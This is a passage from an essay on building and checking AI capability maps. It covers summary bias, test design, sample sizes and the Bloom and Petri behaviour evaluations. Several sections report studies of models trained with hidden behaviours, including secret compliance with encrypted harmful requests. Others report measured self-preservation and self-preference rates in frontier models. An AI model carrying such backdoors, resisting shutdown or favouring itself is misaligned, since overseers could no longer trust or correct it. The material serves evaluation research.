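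The overview's omissions matter as much as its errors. The three groups listed as surprising failures account for only 20 of the 143 failed tasks. The overview never identifies puzzles, spatial manipulation or data interpretation as weak, though together they account for 55.

GPT-4o's report lists science (97.75%) and history (97.50%) as examples of the highest success rates, although four other rows in the table are at 100%. The report and the table could both be right, because the report's rates are probably per attempt.

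The choice of examples may explain the false weaknesses. Two failed proofs could take up much of the discussion of a group with 19 successes, and GPT-4o wrote the overview from summaries of those discussions.

### How language models generalise when they summarise

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to find conclusions broader than those in the originals. Often the model had left out a detail that limited the finding. Most models drew overly broad conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

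The origami finding has the same fault, and ChatGPT-4o is closely related to the model that wrote the capability report. But the error rates may not apply to the report, because GPT-4o had to draw its own conclusions from task records, whereas a scientific paper already states its conclusions.

The models in the comparison are old, and newer ones would not necessarily do better. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their sample tended to generalise less accurately than earlier ones. They suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. The discovery run used 0.7, so a map-maker could try a lower value for the report at no extra cost.

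A final list can also omit a finding that is present in the raw material. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a language model describe behaviours it learned in training. They tested it on 56 models with hidden behaviours, and for 50 of them (89%) at least some of the raw answers described the behaviour correctly. When an AI investigator with access to the add-on had to list ten guesses about each model, the list included the right one only 59% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts a model even if only some of its answers were correct, while the second is an average over repeated investigations. Still, for some models, the raw answers evidently included correct descriptions that the final lists often missed.

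### Why condense at all

Reading all 1,330 tasks with one answer each would take 21 hours at the human survey's pace of about 57 seconds per task. Reading all 13,300 attempts would take more than 200 hours. Without a map, people usually rely on a handful of examples that someone happened to notice, which leaves out even more information than a map does.

Some findings also appear only when results are condensed. For example, showing that GPT-4o is weaker in mathematics than in most other areas requires counting successes and failures over many tasks, because a single failed problem isn't enough evidence.

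There is weaker evidence that a written summary adds to this. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues examined nine models that had secretly learned to comply with encrypted harmful requests. Between 7% and 28% of the raw answers revealed the behaviour, depending on the model. A summarising step reduced the answers to five ranked guesses, which included the behaviour 57.8% of the time. But if the answers were independent, five picked at random would include a correct one 30% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The summary was quicker to read, but it may have been no more informative than a small random sample. This is a good reason to print a few random tasks beside every summary.

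### Remedies and their costs

The software should keep unplaced tasks out of the labelling step and list them under a plain heading such as "not grouped". If there are 185, reading them would take about three hours. The map-maker should also look at the least typical tasks inside the groups, because t-SNE can place an odd task next to ordinary ones. The map-maker could rank these tasks by hdbscan's outlier scores, preferably computed on the full embeddings instead of the t-SNE plot.

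**Severe tasks need a separate check.** A model can read every task and flag those in which success would be dangerous, whatever row they are in. The 1,330 short calls would probably cost a few dollars at most. Suppose the archive has ten such tasks, and the model catches nine but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. A person would then have to read 75 tasks, which takes a little over an hour at the survey's pace, or longer if the answers need an expert. The report should present the results as individual cases, because even one confirmed success may matter. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the report can give the number of cases and restrict access to the records.

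Each sentence about the subject should cite the identifiers of the tasks that support it, and software can reject identifiers that do not exist. The records must also store which of the two problems each answer belongs to, or a link may show an answer beside the wrong problem. This takes little computation, but a person still has to open the links. Links would have let readers see that the origami claim rested on two overlapping tasks, though they would not have stopped GPT-4o from generalising too far.

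One person could check the 15 bullet points in GPT-4o's overview against the table's 25 rows in under an hour. Software could do part of this by extracting each group that the overview calls strong or weak and looking up its success rate. A simple rule would allow the overview to call a group weak only if its rate is clearly below average, and require it to mention every such group. This rule would have removed proofs and strategic planning from the weaknesses and added puzzles. A claim such as "a surprising depth of understanding in legal principles" would pass because the legal row is at 100%, so someone would still have to read the contracts that GPT-4o drafted to check it.

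## Turning a finding into a repeatable test that can inform a decision

Mathematics, with a success rate of 54.8%, is one of the two best-supported weaknesses on the GPT-4o map. But the evidence is 31 tasks that GPT-4o wrote for itself, under a label that covers both advanced mathematics and problems with several steps. Another team could not use the row to measure the same ability in a newer model. They would need a test with its own questions, and most findings can go through the same eight steps:

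1. Restate the pattern as a claim that a result could contradict.
2. Write a rule for which questions count.
3. Generate new questions that fit the rule.
4. Ask people to check them.
5. Fix the prompt, the settings and the scoring.
6. Choose the number of questions and the pass mark before any model answers them.
7. Freeze everything as a numbered version.
8. Run that version on the original model, then on new ones.

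### A claim that could fail

"Multi-step mathematics is weak" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how many steps, how weak, or at what level. A testable version is "GPT-4o correctly answers fewer than 75% of school-level calculation problems that take three to six dependent steps." The 75% is only an example. In practice, the threshold should depend on the intended use, and could be set at the point where checking the model's answers costs more than it saves.

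The inclusion rule settles which problems count. For this claim, a problem counts if:

- its shortest solution takes three to six calculations, and each one after the first uses an earlier result;
- it needs only whole numbers, fractions and percentages;
- it has one numerical answer.

This rule includes the failed arithmetic task that starts at 5, but excludes proofs, geometry and logic puzzles. It also excludes much of the original row, so the "advanced" half of the label needs a separate test. Two people can independently sort the same 30 candidate problems and compare results to check the rule.

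Software can do the first round of sorting. Zeng and colleagues' prompt for matching questions to skills would work here with the inclusion rule in place of the skill. The prompt includes the question's correct solution and allows only a yes or no answer.

The claim also needs a control. For each problem, the tester can write a version that asks for the same calculations one at a time, with the earlier results supplied. If GPT-4o fails these versions as often as the originals, the number of steps is not the cause.

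### Writing and checking new questions

The tester should use new tasks rather than the 31 archived ones, because the low score on those is the reason for running the test. Zeng and colleagues have a suitable prompt for writing them, although they used it to produce training data. The prompt gives the model a capability and five example questions, with an instruction to use the examples to understand the capability, not as templates. Each new question must ask for a single result and make practical sense. For example, a number of people must be a whole number. At least one of the models that write the questions should come from a different developer than the models being tested.

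Many candidate tasks will be unusable. For FailureScope, Saban had GPT-5.4 write 2,424 tasks aimed at the groups of failures, and 1,203 (49.6%) passed validation. At that rate, an 88-question test would need about 180 candidates.

The valid tasks consist of 396 easy, 412 medium and 290 hard ones, plus 105 variants of existing tasks. If GPT-5.4 wrote equal numbers at each level, validation removed more of the hard tasks. That would make a test easier than intended, so the share of tasks that pass validation at each level is worth recording.

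Saban also found no contamination, meaning that no new task was nearly identical to an existing one. But the threshold was a Jaccard overlap of 0.92, which is very high. If overlap is measured in words, replacing two words in a question of 25 different words with new ones lowers its overlap with the original to 23/27, or 0.85, so the edited question would count as new. A person, or a model that compares meanings, should check the closest matches.

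The variants reword a task, change its values, reorder it, add a distraction or make it more complex. They can show whether a model has memorised a question. If the model solves the original but fails when only the numbers change, it probably doesn't have a reliable method. Variants of one question are closely related, though, so they should not count towards the sample size.

Two people should then solve every candidate question without seeing the answer key. The tester keeps a question only if both answers match the key. At three minutes per question, 180 candidates would take each person nine hours. This is stricter than the survey by Lu and colleagues, in which workers judged whether a task made sense but did not have to solve it.

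Reviewers must check the questions for faults before any model takes the test. Otherwise they tend to examine only the questions the model failed, remove the faulty ones, and leave equally faulty questions that it happened to pass. This raises the score even though the model hasn't improved.

### Fixing the scoring

Code can do all the scoring for this test, but it has to accept equivalent forms of an answer, such as 0.5 and 1/2. The tester fixes the prompt, the temperature, and a generous limit on answer length, and sets the number of attempts to one. Measuring the rate per attempt instead of per task matters little here, because GPT-4o's rate per attempt in the mathematics row was about 56%, close to its rate per task.

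Scoring code needs its own test. Taxi, the system for sorting the steps of AI agents, has a good procedure for this in its regression checks, which detect when a repaired fault returns. Dar gives the example of an agent that must call a certain tool in every run. Whoever writes the check lists past runs in which the agent did not call the tool. Before looking at new runs, the software confirms that the check classifies those old runs as failures.

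A check has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Success | Every relevant run met the requirement |
| Fail | At least one relevant run did not |
| Skip | No run was relevant, so the check tested nothing |
| Error | The check itself is faulty, for example because it missed a known failure |

The discovery run did not make the last distinction, because its software recorded a zero whenever a scoring program crashed. To check the scoring code for the mathematics test, the tester could prepare ten wrong answers that the code must reject and ten correct answers in unusual formats that it must accept.

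### How many questions, and the pass mark

Comparing two models takes more questions than most rows of a map contain. Suppose the older model's true success rate is 55% and the newer one's is 75%. The number of questions for each model is

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) ]² ÷ (b − a)²

where a and b are the two rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here

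n = [ 1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.660 ]² ÷ 0.04 = about 88.

The number rises quickly as the gap narrows.

| True success rates | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 55% and 75% | 88 |
| 60% and 75% | 152 |
| 65% and 75% | about 330 |
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |

A test with 31 questions per model, the same as the number of tasks in the row, would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting even the 20-point gap. It would also be prudent to plan for a smaller gap than the map shows, because a row picked for its low score tends to score higher when retested.

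These must be separate problems, not repeated attempts at a few.

If both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question, which often takes fewer questions. Suppose 25% of the questions are solved by the newer model alone and 5% by the older one alone. The gap is still 20 points, and McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models differ, would need about 57 questions in total to detect it.

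The claim about GPT-4o concerns one model and a fixed threshold of 75%. With 88 questions, the tester can write down the possible conclusions in advance, using the Wilson interval to set the limits.

| Correct answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | The success rate is below 75%, so the claim holds |
| 59 to 73 | Inconclusive |
| 74 or more | The success rate is above 75%, so the claim fails |

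A model with a true rate of 55% would have a more than 98% chance of scoring 58 or lower, while a model at exactly 75% would have about a 4% chance. Without the middle row, readers could easily mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of strength.

### Freezing a version

A version of the test consists of the questions, answer key, prompt, settings, scoring code, pass mark and, if a judge model does any of the scoring, the exact version of that model. Changing any of these creates a new version of the test, which the tester should also run on at least one earlier model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test.

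Evaluators should test GPT-4o first, if it is still available. If it scores 80 out of 88, the weakness was probably specific to the archive, and there is no reason to look for it in other models.

Tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic gives two reasons: the questions can end up in the training data of new models, and models can improve so much that the test no longer measures what its authors wanted to know. Keeping the questions private helps prevent the first problem. To detect it, the tester can write a second set of questions with the same inclusion rule and compare scores. A model that does much better on the old set may have seen those questions in training.

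The solution to the second problem is a harder test with its own name, perhaps for problems with seven to twelve steps. Adding harder questions to the old test without saying so would make a new model look worse than its predecessor.

### Reusing the archive or exploring again

Building a dedicated test for every row would take a lot of work. One alternative is to give a new model the whole archive, as Lu and colleagues did with Llama3-8B, keeping the instructions and scoring of all 1,330 tasks. Another is to do a new run, as they did separately on Llama3-8B, which produced 1,395 tasks.

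| | GPT-4o's archive on Llama3-8B | New run on Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The same for both models | Different |
| Difficulty | Adjusted to GPT-4o | Adjusted to Llama3-8B |
| Allows a comparison of | Success rates, row by row | The kinds of task and failure that each run found |
| Does not show | Failures on tasks that suit Llama3-8B's level | Which model is better, or by how much |

On the shared tasks, Llama3-8B was far behind GPT-4o in multi-step reasoning and structured work, and closer in imaginative writing. The comparison is reasonable because both models faced the same tasks, although GPT-4o had an advantage. Each round of its discovery run started from a task it had already solved, so the archive grew around its strengths.

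The new run found failures at Llama3-8B's own level. For instance, the model could not rotate a three-by-three grid. On a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, it repeated the same deduction until it reached the answer length limit.

The success rates from the two discovery runs, 89.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama3-8B, can't be compared directly because the scientist adjusts the difficulty in response to the subject's results. If Llama3-8B received easier tasks, the 14-point gap understates the difference between the models.

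For a much stronger model, the archived tasks may instead be too easy. GPT-4o already passed 1,187 of the 1,330 tasks, and some of the remaining 143 are faulty or have faulty scoring. A 2026 frontier model might pass almost all the others, so its few failures would reflect flaws in the tasks or scoring more than limits of the model. The archive has also been public since 2025, so new models may have trained on it.

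The two approaches therefore work best together. The old archive can show whether a new model has lost an ability its predecessor had. A new run may expose weaknesses that the old tasks are too easy to reveal, and any important findings can go through the eight steps.

### Testing a few tasks from every group

A tester who can afford only 50 tasks has to decide which ones to run. Random choice gives most of them to the largest groups and may miss the small groups altogether. Saban compared this with choosing tasks by group, using 18 models and the following procedure:

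1. Set one model aside and build the groups from the results of the other 17.
2. Choose a number of tasks and look up how the model that was set aside did on them.
3. Use these results to rank the groups from its weakest to its strongest.
4. Compare the ranking with the one based on all the tasks.

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

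tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With 25 groups there are 300 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.81 means that about 90% of the pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.34 means about 67% are.

| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
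| By benchmark | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| By uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| By item response theory | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| By group | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Choosing by benchmark spreads the tasks over the six source benchmarks. The uncertainty method and item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, both favour the tasks likely to be most informative. Choosing by group is clearly best with 50 tasks, but slightly worse than choosing by benchmark with 100. With 500, the uncertainty method recovers the full ranking, but choosing by group does not.

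The comparison favours choosing by group because the same groups define the ranking that every method must recover. Setting one model aside keeps its results from shaping the groups, but does not remove this advantage. A tester who cares about categories that someone else defined should expect less benefit.

The small budgets also make it unclear what tau measured. Choosing by group is supposed to take at least three tasks from each group, or 75 tasks for 25 groups. But in another version of the experiment, where Saban built the groups from all 18 models, ten tasks gave a tau of 0.94. Ten pass-or-fail results can't rank 25 groups that accurately, so the score probably covers only the groups with enough results. The 0.81 may therefore describe the order of only some of the 25 groups.

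Choosing tasks by group is also a poor way to find out which model is better overall. With 25 tasks chosen this way, the ranking of models by overall accuracy correlated at 0.60 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for tasks chosen at random and 0.77 for tasks chosen using item response theory. Choosing by group is more suitable for a first look at where a model is weak. With only three tasks in a group, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a low rate is only a reason to run more tasks.

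A tester could even skip the new tasks and assume that a model will fail where the most similar known model fails. Saban measured the accuracy of such predictions by AUC, the chance that a group of tasks the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted failure rate than a group it mostly passes. The predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the known models. But the models Saban set aside for testing had similar abilities to the rest, and Saban does not claim that groups built from small open models would suit much stronger ones. The method is least reliable for new frontier models, where it would save the most work.

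### Categories that stay fixed and categories that change

Comparing maps over time also requires using the same categories in each map. If a second map has a row for "quantitative reasoning" where the first had "advanced mathematics", a change in the rate could come from the model or from the new category boundary.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues offer both a method, ErrorMap, which can build new categories for a particular set of failures, and a fixed list of 17 categories, ErrorAtlas. They prefer the fixed list for describing a model's general tendencies, because categories built from one collection of failures can inherit its biases. They plan to update ErrorAtlas as new benchmarks and models appear.

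If a new model fails in a way that a fixed list of categories doesn't cover, the software will put the failure in the nearest existing category, or under "other" if the prompt allows it. A growing "other" category is a useful sign that the list is out of date.

Taxi handles change with version numbers. According to Dar, nobody can edit a category tree once it is published. Any change produces a new version, and earlier versions remain available. The data have separate version numbers, so Taxi can sort new records under an old tree to show how the agents' behaviour has changed, or sort old records under a new tree to apply today's categories to past behaviour. Dar warns that an old tree can become a "stale lens" as behaviour changes.

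The same arrangement would work for capability maps. The map-maker could publish a new tree once or twice a year and sort the previous archive under both the old and new trees each time. If the mathematics rate changes from 55% to 62% on the same records, the seven points come from the change in categories, and only a change beyond that could reflect the model.

### When the finding is about behaviour

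Some findings concern how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users, rather than whether it gets the right answer to a mathematics problem. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present *Bloom*, an open-source tool that turns a written description of such a behaviour into a set of tests. They suggest using Petri, another Anthropic tool that explores a model's behaviour broadly, to discover a behaviour, and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

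Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any example conversations, and writes a detailed account of what to measure.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. A model plays the user and any tools in each scenario, while the model under test responds.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. For their published results on 16 models, Gupta and colleagues used 100 conversations per behaviour and repeated each set three times. Rates can differ widely between models. In Anthropic's published results, the self-preservation rate was 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

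The scenarios are designed to bring out the behaviour, and the simulated user keeps trying until it appears or the conversation reaches its limit, so these rates do not estimate how often users would see it. The rates also depend on which models run the test. For example, one test compared a normal model with one altered to become steadily more enthusiastic. The gap between them was about six points for most of the models that played the user, but about one point for GPT-5.

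Gupta and colleagues insist on reporting every Bloom result with its seed, the file that records the description, examples, models and settings. A seed is less strict than a frozen set of questions, since the same seed can produce new scenarios each time. Bloom can also repeat exact prompts, but only in tests with a single question and answer.

Two checks support the method. Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to show ten quirks, and Bloom clearly separated nine of the altered models from the normal ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.86, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 0.23. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to analyse errors, but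 that is a different job from judging behaviour, so the low correlation may not apply to their work. The comparison may also favour Claude models, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the prompts using those models' mistakes. Still, anyone who changes the judge should repeat the comparison with human scores.

Users of Bloom normally adjust the seed while looking at sample conversations, until the scenarios capture what they want to measure. This is sensible, but they can easily keep adjusting until the behaviour appears. They should freeze the seed before the run they plan to report and exclude the sample conversations from the result. They should also count the basic scenarios, not just the conversations. At one diversity setting, Bloom produces 50 conversations from only ten basic scenarios, so the effective sample is much smaller than 50.

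### Deciding what to train on

A wrong finding does relatively little harm when it only guides the choice of training data, because the main loss is some wasted examples. The evidence for acting on grouped findings is also strongest for this use. Zeng and colleagues found that training on problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree identified improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on general problems. On the 1,000 held-out questions, that is about 37 more correct answers, compared with about 15.

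Across five training runs with different random seeds, the standard error of the final accuracy was only 0.28 points. The same approach worked for code. On DS-1000, a data-science programming benchmark, a DeepSeek model improved from 29.2% to 36.9% after training on problems aimed at five weaknesses. EvalTree's problems also led to higher accuracy than problems based on the other two weakness-finding methods, with the same number of weaknesses and training examples.

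The exact groups seem to matter more for some subjects than for others. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tree built by a different clustering method.

| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| After training, standard EvalTree | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| After training, alternative tree | 52.9% | 33.4% |

Both trees were about equally useful in mathematics, but in programming the alternative tree produced little more than half the gain. A developer should therefore judge a map used for this purpose by the improvement on held-out questions, even if its groups look sensible.

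The frozen test questions must stay out of the training data. After a developer trains on similar problems, a few unrelated rows are also worth checking, in case the model has become worse at something else.

### Choosing between models

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 1.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of general benchmarks. Pro's mean score was 4.8% higher, and it made far fewer errors in computation and far fewer from incomplete reasoning. They suggest that Pro may be worth its price for work that involves calculation, but not for work that is mainly text generation.

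The first half of this advice follows from the error counts, at least for calculations like those in the benchmarks. The second half is less well supported, because the categories describe errors that the benchmarks could detect, and a buyer of marketing copy may care about style, which these errors barely cover. Both models are old, so the example is useful mainly for its method.

Buyers should also distinguish the number of errors from their distribution. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that reasoning errors were a larger share of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. A larger share does not have to mean more errors, as these invented figures show:

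| | All errors | Reasoning errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Model B | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Model B has the higher share but makes fewer reasoning errors. If both models answered the same questions, someone choosing a model for reasoning should prefer Model B.

A buyer can use a capability map to narrow the choice to two or three models and decide what to test. The final comparison should use the buyer's own work, such as 88 invoices or contracts, with the price and pass mark set beforehand.

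Sometimes a grouped finding means the test should be repaired. Dar used Taxi to examine four AI agents that judged whether 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software were real. All four were wrong about the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Searching the file paths showed that 265 of the 574 came from one software project. The code there looked vulnerable, but the benchmark labelled most of the warnings as false alarms. Dar suggests that either the labels are wrong or the benchmark counts older flaws as false alarms. A buyer relying on the scores might have rejected an agent for giving reasonable answers.

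### Deciding whether to release a model

Anthropic says it has used Petri, an automated exploration tool, in the pre-release alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates a range of scenarios, and another scores the new model's responses for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

This shows that such results reach the people who assess a model, but not that they have changed a release. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, is useful here when it includes what the developer did about each finding, such as retraining the model, adding a safeguard or accepting the risk. Without a response, it is hard to argue that a finding influenced the decision.

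The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model was the least biased of four Claude models towards choosing itself when it had an interest in the decision. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the test with Bloom, using four example conversations, and got the same ranking but different rates. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased when the researchers changed the number of examples, the length of the conversations and the evaluator's reasoning effort.

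A release rule that requires a new model to show less bias than the last one is therefore likely to give the same answer under different settings, as long as both models are given the same test. But a rule that requires a rate below 10% means little without a fixed seed and judge, since a change of settings could change whether a model passes.

Lu and colleagues advise keeping the existing tests alongside discovery, and for a release decision the main reason to do so is coverage. The scientist chooses what to explore, so it may not propose the dangerous tasks that an expert would insist on, and a rare dangerous ability can go unnoticed in a row with a good success rate. Existing tests cover known risks every time, and discovery may add some that nobody had thought of.

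### Which claims need a dedicated test

| Claim | Is the map enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o failed many of the puzzle tasks in this archive | Yes | Links to the records |
| Puzzles and mathematics deserve the next tests | Yes | A check that the failures are real |
| The model can do a particular thing at least once | Yes, with the record | Someone who can confirm the answer |
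| The model solves fewer than 75% of multi-step calculations | No | New questions and a pass mark |
| The new model is better at them than the old one | No | The same frozen test for both |
| The model is good enough for a company's contracts | No | Real contracts, with lawyers as judges |
| The model cannot do something dangerous | No | Experts who try hard to make it succeed |

One confirmed success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures can prove that it can't. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 88 failures, the success rate could still be about 3%, and it takes 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%. These limits apply only to the prompts and tools in the test. A user who makes thousands of attempts or finds a better prompt could still succeed.
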